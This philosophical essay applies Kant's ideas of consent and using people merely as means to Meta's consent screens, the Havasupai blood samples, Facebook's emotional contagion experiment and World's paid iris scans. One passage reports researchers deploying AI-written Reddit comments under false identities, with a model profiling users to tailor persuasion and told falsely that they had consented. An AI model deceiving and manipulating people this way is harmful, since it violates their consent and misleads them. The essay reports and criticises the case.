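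BEUC considers the phrase "free of charge" misleading because Meta earns money from users' data. Most users, though, would probably take it to mean only that they pay no money, which is correct. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether a company misleads consumers if it advertises such a service as free.

Nobody can understand every step of a modern advertising system, and a consent screen that listed them all would leave most people knowing less. One reasonable test for including a fact is whether leaving it out would change many people's answers. By that test, the screen should probably mention the clinic and can omit the layout of Meta's servers.

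### How the design of a screen changes choices

Designers call layouts and wording "dark patterns" when they steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. Two experiments with cookie notices, the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking, show how much design can affect people's choices.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling, Fahl and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notices on a German website and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. Visitors were more willing to accept tracking when asked to choose yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Utz and colleagues estimated that if websites preselected nothing and asked about each purpose, fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies.

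*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues, 2020) tested eight common consent notice designs on 40 people. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

The second experiment was small, and neither experiment tested Meta's screens. People may also think harder about spending €120 a year than about dismissing a banner. Still, the missing button closely resembles BEUC's main complaint about Meta, that the less personalised option does not appear until later. The effect may have been stronger before January 2026, because Meta told people they were "all set" after the first choice. BEUC thinks most of them never reached the second. Meta has removed that message and now requires an answer, which is an improvement.

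BEUC also objects to Meta's defaults and wording. It believes Meta usually preselects personalised ads for existing users by carrying over a setting that many of them never chose. Meta tells users who consider the other option that the ads "will be less related to your interests". This may be accurate, but Meta could just as accurately have said that it will use less of their data.

### Manipulation as a wrong to rational agency

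Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. It bypasses people's judgement, whereas persuasion gives them reasons and leaves them to decide. On this account, a preselected option is manipulative if its designer relies on users not noticing how it affects them.

Korsgaard's point about the lender who sees through a false promise also applies to layout tricks, which often stop working once the user sees through them. A user who agrees to tracking because of such a trick therefore cannot also have agreed to the trick itself.

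Some manipulation is visible, however. A user may know why an app asks the same question every morning and still say yes to make it stop. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, therefore argues that manipulation is careless influence, whether or not it is hidden. Manipulators want a certain result and do not care whether their method helps the other person see good reasons for it. This seems to me the more useful account for consent screens. Every screen needs some layout, and one option has to come first, so influence alone cannot be the fault. Whether a screen is manipulative depends on whether its designers chose the layout to help people understand the options or to get more of them to agree.

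Meta's internal tests might settle that question. BEUC notes that the company has offered no proof that it tested the new screens for neutrality, but that does not show that Meta designed them to mislead.

Klenk's account also explains why an experiment does not have to identify the people whose choices a design changed. If a missing button raises consent from, say, 50 to 72 people in every 100, the 50 might have agreed anyway. But a careless designer has shown the same disregard for their judgement as for that of the other 22, and has treated all 72 as clicks to be collected.

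### Users who know what they are trading

Many users would say they understand the bargain and like it. They get messages, photographs and a way to advertise a small business, and in return they see ads that are sometimes useful. Meta says personalised advertising brings huge benefits to users, advertisers and the European economy. Choosing to exchange some privacy for a service is an exercise of humanity in Kant's sense, and his objection to states that treat their citizens as children would apply to a law that banned personalised ads for everyone's good. It applies less to the DMA, because the DMA leaves people free to choose such ads.

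The experiments give reason to distrust clicks as evidence of what people want, whether they accept or refuse tracking. If people tend to leave a screen as they find it, a low rate of consent when nothing is preselected may reflect inertia as much as a wish for privacy. So the experiments do not quite support the claim, which critics of Meta sometimes make in reply, that people do not really want tracking.

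A user who knows what they are agreeing to may still get a bad deal. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that in 2026 Meta lost an appeal in a competition case in which millions of Facebook users are seeking damages for the use of their data. But an unfair deal is a different complaint from a lack of consent, since someone who willingly sells a bicycle for half its value has still consented to the sale.

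A well-informed adult who compares all the options and chooses personalised ads gives genuine consent, even if many others who click the same button do not. Meta cannot tell from the click alone who has genuinely consented. If it cares about the difference, it has to design the screen so that fewer people agree by accident.

### A company that asks because it has to

Even if everyone who agreed on Meta's screens did so freely and with full understanding, it would still matter, on Kleingeld's account, whether the company makes its use of people conditional on their consent out of moral principle or only because the law requires it.

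Meta's own documents suggest that it offered users a choice because of legal pressure rather than on principle. Meta writes that it disagreed with the Commission's interpretation of the DMA but engaged with it "to avoid significant fines", and that its less personalised option goes far beyond what the law requires. According to the ICO, Meta targeted people in Britain with ads under its standard terms until the regulator intervened. A company's report to a regulator is weak evidence of what its staff believe, and some of them may care a great deal about users' choices. It is also debatable whether a company has maxims or only the people who run it do. But if Meta had always held the principle that users should choose, it would presumably have asked them before 2023.

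If Meta complies only to avoid a fine, it resembles Kant's merchant, who is honest out of self-interest. The law can make Meta show an honest screen and obey a refusal, but it cannot make anyone there respect users on principle, since adopting an end is a free act. If the Commission fined companies for lacking that principle, the fine would give them a new reason to display it. Courts do consider intentions, for example when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. But a company can intend to obey a refusal from any motive, including fear, and it meets the law's requirements once it obeys.

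On Kleingeld's account, a company that asks for consent only out of fear uses even users who are happy to agree merely as means, because fear rather than their agreement limits what it does. The action may still be permissible, as it is with the rescuer who wants to be famous. On Fahmy's account, the company does not use them merely as means if it violates no duty to them. Her verdict is easier to accept in the case of a user who read an honest consent screen and gladly agreed. Kleingeld's account explains why that user might still distrust a company that would have used her data without asking if it had thought it could.

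## Research on Havasupai blood samples and Facebook feeds

Anyone who accuses a company of using people merely as means because of how it handles their data assumes that using the data is using the people, and that assumption needs an argument. A laboratory that tests blood ten years after the donor gave it might be using only the blood. Two American research projects raise the problem in different ways, because one team had samples from people's bodies and the other controlled what people saw on a screen.

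### Blood given for diabetes research

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe of about 650 people whose village lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into its high rate of diabetes. Drabiak-Syed (2010) reports in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* that the disease affected 45 per cent of the men and half of the women.

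Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably would not be interested. She prepared a grant application for schizophrenia research almost immediately, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). Researchers took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992, although Drabiak-Syed says collection continued until 1994. By November 1991 Markow had reported that the Havasupai varied too little genetically for genes to explain their diabetes.

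The donors did not all agree to the same thing. In the first year, more than 100 people signed a form that gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The psychiatrist who collected these forms recalled telling people that the project was about diabetes, but he also mentioned schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. His successor found in 1991 that people were reluctant to sign anything, so he asked for consent orally. He told them that the research was about diabetes, as he himself believed.

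Researchers used the samples for more than a decade. Drabiak-Syed reports that 23 papers and dissertations drew on them, and that 15 of these dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration research supported the theory that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, but the Havasupai believe they originated in the canyon. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, asked a doctoral candidate at his presentation whether he had permission to use the blood. He had assumed that Markow had obtained it. Two months later the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

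Markow argued in her defence that the form allowed research on any disease or behavioural problem. This is a reasonable reading, and it covers schizophrenia but not migration, which is neither a disease nor a behaviour. The defence also does not apply to donors who never saw the form. Markow maintains that those donors signed too, and that the forms went missing when she moved to another university.

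Tilousi and other donors sued. A federal court dismissed their claim about informed consent in 2005, reasoning that they had known someone would draw their blood, so their consent to the blood draw was effective even if they had been deceived into giving it. Drabiak-Syed objects that they had agreed to a research project, not just to a blood draw. Kleingeld's account of genuine consent supports her objection, since it requires people to know what end they will serve.

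The Arizona Court of Appeals was more sympathetic in 2008 and revived claims that a lower court had dismissed on a procedural ground. It thought that unauthorised tests naturally injure people, even those who gave their samples voluntarily. It cited a case in which a student gave his school blood for a rubella test and later learned that the school had also tested it for HIV.

The case never reached trial. In April 2010 the Arizona Board of Regents, which runs the state's universities, agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe (Bloomberg Law, *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples*, 2010). The university also returned the blood and apologised. In a joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010), the board's president said the board had long wanted to "remedy the wrong that was done". University officials still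 denied wrongdoing, according to Inside Higher Ed.

### A week of altered feeds

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the selection of friends' posts that users see on opening the site, for 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook wanted to know whether moods spread between people who are not in direct contact. He published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University.

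Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. In one group, the feed left out each positive post with a probability of 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the user. In another group, it did the same with negative posts. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts remained on the pages of the friends who wrote them. The software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, which totalled about 122 million words, without the researchers reading any of the text.

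| | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points |

The largest of these changes is about one word in a thousand, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The experiment also measured the words people posted rather than their moods. Someone whose friends seem gloomy might keep quiet about a promotion out of tact. The paper rules out simple imitation because hiding one kind of post also increased the opposite kind of word, but tact could also produce that pattern.

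The paper stated that everyone who opens a Facebook account agrees to the company's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Agreeing to this general policy falls far short of what Kleingeld requires, because the policy did not tell users that Facebook might hide their friends' good news to see how they would react.

The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collected conflicting statements about the study's ethics review from those involved. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, said the researchers had told her that Cornell's ethics board approved the study. By her account, the board treated the data as already existing because Facebook filters feeds all the time. Cornell instead said that no review had been necessary because Hancock saw only results and so was not directly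 engaged in research on people. Yet the paper credits Hancock and Guillory with helping to design the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they received a finished dataset. None of the statements shows that anyone outside Facebook examined the plan before the company changed the feeds.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, stood by the decision to publish. He noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US government's standard for research on people. But he was concerned that its methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

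### When does someone use another person?

Philosophers have written far more about the word "merely" than about "use". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two definitions of using someone, neither of which implies that the use is wrong. Under the simpler definition, you use a person if you intentionally do something to them to achieve an end of your own. A passenger who boards a bus to get across town uses the driver. But the definition also covers a concert usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony, and it sounds wrong to say that she uses him, since he is only in her way.

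Scanlon and Alexander Guerrero therefore add the condition that the agent must intend some aspect of the other person, their presence or participation, to contribute to the end. In Kerstein's version, you use someone if you do something "to or with" them to achieve your end and intend their presence or participation to help. The usher does not use the spectator, because she would have been better off if he had stayed at home.

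A remark in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* suggests a third approach. He says that to acquire a part of a human being is to acquire the whole person, because a person is an absolute unity (6:278). He is explaining why someone who uses another's body for sexual pleasure uses the person and not just some organs. Kant was thinking of a living body, and blood in a freezer no longer belongs to that unity. Applying his argument to blood and DNA therefore requires a further premise that a sample remains part of the donor after it has left them.

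The encyclopedia does not settle whether using someone's cells or social media records counts as using that person. The verdicts in this table follow from the definitions, but the writers do not state them.

| | Doing something to the person | Also intending their presence or participation to help | Using a part of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing blood for a study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing a stored sample years later | No | Only if the sample counts as an aspect of the donor | Only if the sample is still part of the donor |
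| Hiding posts to see how a user reacts | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Counting words in posts people have already written | No | Perhaps, since their writing helps | No |
| Drawing conclusions about someone from relatives' samples | No | No | No |
| Analysing anonymised written records | No | Doubtful | No |

For the second row, it matters when Markow decided to study schizophrenia. If Markow already intended to do so when the donors gave blood, then drawing it was itself a use of the donors for that purpose, and we don't need a theory of stored samples to reach that conclusion. The doctoral candidate of 2003 is a harder case, because he did nothing to the donors and may never have met them. Kleingeld would also excuse him if he was not to blame for believing that they had consented.

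Facebook clearly used the people whose feeds it altered, since it changed what they saw and needed their reactions. Whether it also used their friends is less clear. It hid the friends' posts and needed those posts to be missing, so on Scanlon's account the friends were more like the spectator on the balcony than the bus driver. Someone who announced a birth that week and heard nothing from her cousins might still have a complaint, but it would be that Facebook had obstructed her rather than used her.

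Removing names affects the verdicts less than one might expect. The GDPR stops applying once nobody can trace data to a person. But if using someone's blood is using that person, taking the name off the tube makes no difference. The migration research did not need names, and removing them would not have answered the tribe's complaint. Anonymised written records are different. Once a statistical office has reduced census answers to totals, it is hard to argue that it is still using the people who filled in the forms, so any objection has to be about how it collected the answers.

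Researchers can draw wrong conclusions about people without using them. In a 1991 grant application, Markow wrote that 7 per cent of the Havasupai had schizophrenia, compared with 1 per cent of other populations, and that everyone affected descended from one medicine man of the 1880s. A pharmacist who oversaw the tribe's medical services knew of no diagnostic study that could have produced the figure. The claim covered Havasupai who had given no blood, and none of the accounts implies that the research used them. If the claim was careless, it wronged them in another way, closer to defamation, which Kant treats as a separate failure of respect.

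Acting on such a conclusion may still amount to using the person it concerns. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. Its instructions falsely said that the users had consented. The researchers then used the guesses to pick arguments that would work on that person. This is using someone on either of the modern definitions, though guessing their politics from old posts may not be. A user who thought he was talking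 to a trauma counsellor could not have consented to being used in this way.

### Specimens put to a new purpose

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* (2013) develops the idea that we use people by using their capacities, and then applies it to explain the moral dangers of using donated specimens for purposes the donors did not intend. These capacities include physical ones, as when a surgeon repairs a patient's heart with a vein from her leg.

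His idea fits the surgeon's case better than it fits research on stored samples. A stored sample is the product of a body's capacities, but nobody is exercising those capacities when a technician thaws it. The later researchers did rely on the donors' decision to give blood, because they would have had no samples to study in 2003 if people had not agreed in 1990 to help with research on diabetes. That decision is a form of participation, so the later research can count as a use of the donors under the second definition, even if we don't treat their blood as part of them.

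The Prindle Institute considers the objection that donated material is different because all sorts of things may happen to it after the donation. People who give blood for transfusions do not choose who receives it, but they give it without conditions and know they will have no say. The Havasupai gave their blood for a particular purpose. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows a car to drive to hospital and then rents it out for the weekend cannot defend himself by pointing out that people also give cars away.

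American courts have not settled the matter. In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital*, a federal court in Florida held in 2003 that people who contributed tissue to research on a genetic disease were donors, not human subjects whose informed consent the law required. The Havasupai donors would have had a weak case under that ruling, although the Florida plaintiffs objected to the hospital's restrictions on a genetic test their tissue had helped create, not to the use of their tissue for other research.

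### "Respect for persons" in the Belmont Report

American research ethics has its own principle for such cases, respect for persons. It is one of three principles in the Belmont Report, along with beneficence and justice, and it means that "individuals should be treated as autonomous agents" and that people with diminished autonomy are entitled to protection. A national commission completed the report in 1978, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published it, and it became the basis of the Common Rule.

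The report does not mention Kant, although this sounds like his Formula of Humanity and many people assume that it comes from him. The report presents its principles as ones "generally accepted in our cultural tradition", and it describes an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act accordingly. That is personal autonomy, which is closer to what Kant calls humanity than to what he calls autonomy.

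In *Respect for Persons*, Millum and Bromwich (2020) use a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall to explain the kind of respect the Belmont principle demands. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone, so it varies with what they are like. Recognition respect means letting the fact that someone is a person limit what you do, however foolish or wicked they are. The Belmont principle demands recognition respect, as Kant does.

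Millum and Bromwich disagree with Kant about who counts as a person. A three-year-old has barely developed the capacities on which Kant bases respect, yet the limit on research risk is stricter for a small child than for a consenting adult. Millum and Bromwich therefore read the principle of respect for persons as respect for people's rights, which researchers can apply without deciding what makes someone a person. On this reading, the part of the principle that protects children and people with dementia does not depend on Kant's argument.

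The rules based on the report are also more flexible than Kant's ban. Researchers must explain the purposes of a study, which Markow's team arguably failed to do for migration. But an ethics board may waive consent if all of the following are true:

- the risk is minimal
- the waiver will not harm the participants' rights or welfare
- the study would be impracticable otherwise
- the researchers tell participants about it afterwards, where appropriate

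Facebook might have met most of these conditions. Telling users in advance that their feeds would show fewer cheerful posts could have spoiled the experiment, but the company could have messaged each of them on 19 January, or asked for volunteers for unspecified experiments some months before. On Kleingeld's account, low risk does not excuse using people without their consent.

### Uses that nobody notices

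A defender of both projects might say that the people involved lost nothing. The donors had no further need of the blood, and the Facebook users would not miss a few posts. If someone never finds out how their blood or data was used and the use never affects them, it is not obvious what they could complain about.

The facts do not quite fit this defence. Lawyers for the Havasupai donors wrote in 2003 that many of them had become afraid to visit the health clinic or give blood for their own treatment. The Facebook paper argued that its tiny effects mattered because, at the company's scale, they would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day and could affect public health. It is awkward to call a result important and then excuse the experiment as trivial. The averages also do not show how the week-long experiment affected a user who was already depressed.

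The donors were upset about what had already happened to their blood, which would have happened even if none of them had ever learned of it. A defender of the research could reply that they became distressed only when they found out. But if the discovery was the whole problem, then Tilousi caused it by asking her question, and the university's mistake was to hold the presentation in public. Almost nobody would accept those conclusions.

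The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of using someone without harming them. A salesman threatens to tell his colleagues that their office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him some sales leads. Everyone already knows that she is, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. She takes the threat as a bad joke and hands them over. Some philosophers think he has wronged her although she is no worse off. Others, including Scanlon, would say that he has only revealed a bad attitude. Kant's view of false promises suggests that he would agree with the first group. On that view, a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan has used the lender merely as a means, even if he later wins the lottery and repays it.

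This does not make every unnoticed use wrong. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, lost hikers see a man who knows the way down the mountain. They follow him and keep out of sight because they are embarrassed to need his help. They use his knowledge and give him no chance to refuse, but it would be harsh to say they wrong him. Papadaki suggests that preventing someone's choice matters only if they had a right to make it, and the man on the mountain has no right to decide who walks behind him.

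The Havasupai donors did have a right to decide. The researchers got the blood by telling the donors what it was for, so the donors had a right to hold the researchers to that purpose, whether or not they would ever check. The hikers, by contrast, had asked the man for nothing and promised him nothing.

Facebook's experiment falls somewhere between the two. Users had no right to any particular selection of posts, and the company changes the selection constantly. But according to the paper, the selection is meant to show people what they will find most relevant and engaging. For one week, Facebook also used the selection to test whether it could change how people expressed themselves, and users who relied on the feed for news of their friends had no way of knowing. The case against the company would be stronger if it had promised to select posts only by how much they would interest the reader,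 and weaker if it had told users plainly that it experiments on them.

The same reasoning applies to a secretly copied file. If a patient tells a clinic about her illness to get treatment and an employee copies her file for a private purpose, the employee wrongs her, even if she never finds out and nothing in her life changes. If a stranger instead works out the illness from her public remarks, nobody has broken the terms on which she gave the information, and a Kantian who objects has to find some other duty that the stranger owed her.

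## Payment for iris scans: price, dignity and ownership

The Havasupai donors gave their blood without payment, whereas the World project has offered cryptocurrency to people who let a machine photograph their eyes. Regulators have asked whether people who accept such an offer consent freely. Kant's remarks on price also raise the question of whether people may sell information about their own bodies at all.

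### The scans and the Brazilian ban

Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, runs World, originally called Worldcoin. Customers look into a device called an orb, which photographs their irises and gives them a World ID. They can use the ID to prove online that they are human. According to The Record, the company expects it to become harder to tell humans from AI on the internet. In most countries, anyone who gets a World ID can also claim some of the project's cryptocurrency.

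A reporter from the Brazilian news agency Agência Mural visited one of the scanning shops in February 2025. According to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025), the scan and the payment take only seconds. The company told the agency that it uses the scans to train identity-checking software, which it planned to sell.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began investigating Tools for Humanity in November 2024 and in January 2025 ordered it to stop paying for scans in Brazil, in cryptocurrency or any other form. The company replied that it complied with all Brazilian laws (Free Malaysia Today, *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans*, 2025). It appealed, lost on 10 February and paused its scanning.

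The company then tried twice to keep some form of payment. In March it proposed that its staff stop discussing the money and that users claim it through a separate app. It also wanted to justify the scans as fraud prevention instead of relying on consent. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected both ideas for the ANPD's board. Users would still get the money, so the company had only put a "layer of distance" between scan and payment. The company also could not switch to a new legal ground once the ANPD had questioned whether people's consent was valid.

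In May the company proposed to pay nothing for a person's own scan. A day after being scanned, that person could invite friends and earn cryptocurrency for each one who also had a scan. The ANPD's inspectors thought this broke the link between scan and payment. Sabbat (2025) disagreed in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, because the company would still pay only when someone new handed over biometric data. Two fellow directors voted with him on 1 August. He stressed that the ANPD had banned only the payment, not the scanning, and only until it could assess the risks in detail. The position in 2026 therefore depends on that assessment.

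Kenya's High Court went further in May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a civil society group. Crowds had queued in Nairobi in 2023 to have their irises scanned for tokens worth about $50, until the government suspended the scans. The court found that the company had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had used the tokens to induce consent. It ordered the company to delete the Kenyan data within seven days, whereas the Brazilian ban on payment does not cover scans the company had already bought.

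### Does money make consent less free?

Sabbat quotes the ANPD's main argument from an earlier vote by another director, Miriam Wimmer, who called the payment an undue interference with people's autonomous will. Wimmer wrote that many users took part mainly or only for the money and gave little thought to the risks or even the purpose. Some felt compelled to agree because they needed money immediately, and many seemed not to know that they were joining a global identity scheme. Sabbat adds that the company concentrated its scanning posts in poorer areas.

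Wimmer means personal autonomy. Someone who sells a scan to pay an electricity bill still has an autonomous will in Kant's sense. The votes do not depend on Kant because they rest on Brazilian law, which requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal.

Payment does not generally seem to make a choice unfree. Most people would not work without wages, yet their employment contracts are valid. World also differs from Meta, which charged people who refused tracking. Someone who turns down World's tokens keeps everything they had, so the payment is what Nozick calls an offer rather than a threat.

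Wimmer's narrower point about need is much stronger. It fits Kleingeld's view that people do not genuinely consent if someone exploits their dire need. But the ban also covers people who are not in need, such as a well-paid dentist who has read about the project and would like the tokens. The finding that people did not know the purpose is first of all a reason to inform them better. It supports a ban on payment only if the money stops people from taking that information in. That seems plausible for someone behind on the rent, but it needs evidence.

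### Kant's argument against selling oneself

A buyer and a seller treat the thing sold and the money as equivalents. Since nothing is equivalent to what has dignity (4:434), to sell something that has dignity is to treat it as if it had only a price. Humanity has dignity, so nobody may sell their humanity, which rules out selling oneself into slavery.

Kant needs a claim about ownership to get from humanity to the body. He writes that people can be their own masters but not their own owners. They may not dispose of themselves as they please, because they are accountable to the humanity in their own person (6:270). According to students' notes from his ethics lectures, he also argued that only a person can own something and only a thing can be property, so someone who owned himself would have to be both a person and a thing (27:386).

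Kant concludes that people may not sell a tooth for transplanting into someone else's mouth (6:423). The argument in his lectures does not establish this. It might show that nobody can own their whole self, but an extracted tooth is a thing, and a person can own it without contradiction. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant gives a different reason, that losing an organ is a way of partly murdering oneself. He condemns giving the tooth away as well as selling it, so the wrong is mainly the damage to the body. The passage therefore offers little help to a regulator who allows free scans and forbids paid ones.

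### Dignity as a value and as a status

Wood and Korsgaard think that dignity is a value persons have, and that we must respect people because they have it. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, defend an extreme version of this view, on which each person has infinite value that no amount of money can match. They add that two persons have twice the value of one, and that this is why it is better to save two lives than one. The arithmetic fails, because doubling an infinite cardinal number gives the same number.

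Bader thinks that any reading of dignity as a value allows calculations of this kind. If dignity is a value, more of it seems better, so one could justify using one person merely as a means to stop two others from being used that way. He also argues that dignity cannot be goodness without limitation because, for Kant, only a good will is good in that way, yet people with a bad will also have dignity.

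Sensen goes further and denies that dignity "carries any justificatory weight" (quoted in Bader). On Sensen's reading, the moral law requires us to respect people, and talk of their dignity expresses this requirement without explaining it. Bader himself thinks dignity is a status that determines for whom a maxim must be universalisable. Someone acting on a maxim has to ask whether another person could act on it towards them, but not whether a stone could.

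These readings lead to different arguments about World. If dignity is a value, someone might claim that a scan shares in the worth of the person it identifies, as many people think a corpse does. On Sensen's reading, critics must show that paying for scans breaks the moral law before they can say that it offends against dignity. On Bader's reading, only beings capable of acting morally have dignity, so an image of an iris has none. Both readings treat dignity as a status and shift the focus to how the company treats the seller. That seems the better focus even if dignity is a value, because Wood and Korsgaard locate that value in rational nature, not in eyes.

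### How the body belongs to innate right

Kant's philosophy of law links the body to freedom without relying on dignity. Innate right is each person's independence from constraint by others' choices. *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (Hasan, 2023) explains why it must include a right to one's body. For Kant, choosing something, unlike wishing for it, involves setting out to get it. A man who wants ice cream is only wishing for it until he goes to the freezer. If other people could decide whether his legs moved, he could not choose anything independently of them. He also needs authority over his own hand before he can claim land or shake on a deal. His right to his body therefore comes before property and contract, and he does not have to acquire it.

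Kant calls the body "internally mine". Hasan takes "mine" here to mean "not yours". In this sense, the word identifies who may decide about the body, but does not imply that the person can sell it as they could sell a hammer.

Kant uses an apple to show where innate right stops (6:247–248). If you tear an apple from my hand, you wrong me by interfering with my body, but if you take it after I have put it down, you wrong me only if I own it. Hasan compares this to a 1967 Texas case in which a hotel employee snatched a plate from Emmit Fisher, a Black mathematician, and shouted that the club would not serve him. The employee never touched Fisher, but the court held that the protection of his person extended to what he was holding.

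World's staff would violate innate right if they forced someone's head towards an orb, but not if the person stepped up willingly. Once the data are on a server, they resemble the apple on the table, and the person needs a further right, from a contract or a statute, to control them. This might change if World IDs became the normal way to open a bank account or sign a lease. Blocking someone's ID would then stop them from acting, much as the employee stopped Fisher.

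### Hair, hired labour and books

There seems to be no published Kantian analysis of World, so the comparisons here apply Kant's remarks to a case he could not have foreseen. A scan takes nothing from the eye, so selling hair is a closer comparison than selling a tooth. Kant says that cutting one's hair is no crime against oneself, since hair is not an organ, but that cutting it to sell is "not altogether free from blame" (6:423). He does not explain why, and such mild criticism is weak support for a ban.

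Kant also allows people to hire out their labour for a price (6:285), but the work must be definite in kind and amount (6:330). Otherwise the employer could use up the worker's powers entirely, and the worker would in effect have given himself away as property. Looking into an orb is definite enough and takes a few seconds. But the company pays for data that it may use for years, and people cannot change their irises as they would a password. The ANPD was concerned that the processing was irreversible and that its purposes were unclear.

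Kant's limit on labour contracts is probably his best objection to World's terms, and it applies whatever the price. The company could meet that limit by paying for one stated use and deleting the data after a set date.

Even if we treat the scan as a thing separate from the person, with a price like any other thing, Kant's view of books shows that buying it does not settle what the buyer may do with it. In a 1785 essay on unauthorised publishing, he argued that someone who buys a copy of a book may burn it in front of the author but may not reprint it. A reprint makes the author speak to the public without his consent, which violates his innate right (8:86). So Kant thought that an object could belong entirely to its buyer while some uses of it still wronged the person it came from.

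A thief who logs in with a stolen World ID makes its holder appear to act. Kant's argument about books would support a right against such impersonation, which the holder would keep even after selling the scan. The argument would not support an objection to training software on the scan, because an iris pattern is not speech and the training does not make anyone say anything.

### Property or part of the person?

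Some writers want the law to give people ownership of data about themselves, partly so that they can share in the profits. Francis Cheneval defends this with John Locke's theory that people own themselves and come to own what they mix their labour with. Mainz (2021) argues in *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer* that Cheneval's view faces a dilemma. The title of his reply, *But Anyone Can Mix Their Labor*, suggests one difficulty, which is that people can also work on data about others. World's engineers surely worked harder on the iris data than the people who looked into the orb, so Locke's theory could favour the engineers' claim to own it.

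Kant rejects Locke's premise that people own themselves, and he treats working on land as only one sign that someone has taken possession of it (6:265). He could still accept property in data, since he thinks people may own external things and that a state must secure such ownership. As Miola notes, people whose data a company processes on the basis of consent have a right to withdraw that consent, but they would lose this right if they owned the data and sold it outright.

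*A Noxious Market for Personal Data* (2020) makes a related objection, drawing on Debra Satz's and Michael Sandel's work on the limits of markets. It argues that where legal protection is weak, as in parts of Africa, Asia and South America, people can still be exploited whether or not they own their data.

Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, defend the opposite view, which they call data personalism. They describe personal data as "rights-laden emanations of the person" and want the law to protect them as a human right, with some limits that nobody can lift by consenting. One of them, Garrido Merchán (2026), says in *The Dignity-Centric Stack* that the view takes its ban on treating people merely as means from Kant, and its idea that data are not a detachable commodity from the French philosopher Emmanuel Mounier. That is fair to Kant, who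 has no theory that information about people is part of them.

"Emanation" is a vague word, because footprints also come from a person, and nobody has a human right to the footprints they left on a beach. Kant's example of the author is clearer, because it shows when using something that comes from a person wrongs them, and why.

Data personalism also provides weaker grounds for objecting to payment than one might expect. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues accept that data are a factor of production, complain that users capture little of the value, and want to redistribute it without "collapsing dignity into a price mechanism". But someone who gets a share of the value in return for a scan looks a lot like someone who has sold the scan. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues could reply that a dividend paid to everyone does not depend on agreeing to anything, so it puts no pressure on the poor to agree.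 This seems a good reply, and it implies that the objection is to the pressure rather than to the payment itself.

### The poor seller's choice

Another paper by Mainz, *Are Markets in Personal Information Morally Impermissible?* (2021), defends such markets against the charge that they exploit poor people. He argues that if the problem is that poor people have too few options, taking one away does not help them. He finds the case for allowing these markets at least as strong as the case for allowing people to sell kidneys or work in sweatshops. He does not rule out a different objection from the philosopher Beate Rössler, that selling data from one's social relations distorts autonomy and identity. Her objection applies better to private messages than to iris scans.

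Mainz adds that a state could regulate a market instead of banning it. For example, it could let people sell only if they earn more than a certain amount. But this would shut out the people who most want the money. A minimum price, or Kant's requirement of a definite use, would help them more.

Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans raises the same concern. Suppose a cleaner in São Paulo is short of money, understands what World will do with her scan, and thinks the tokens are worth it. The ban lets the company scan her but not pay her, and it is hard to see how this respects her. Kant objects to governments that treat citizens as children, and he does not let the law enforce duties to oneself. So even if she has a duty to herself to guard her privacy, that duty cannot justify the ban.

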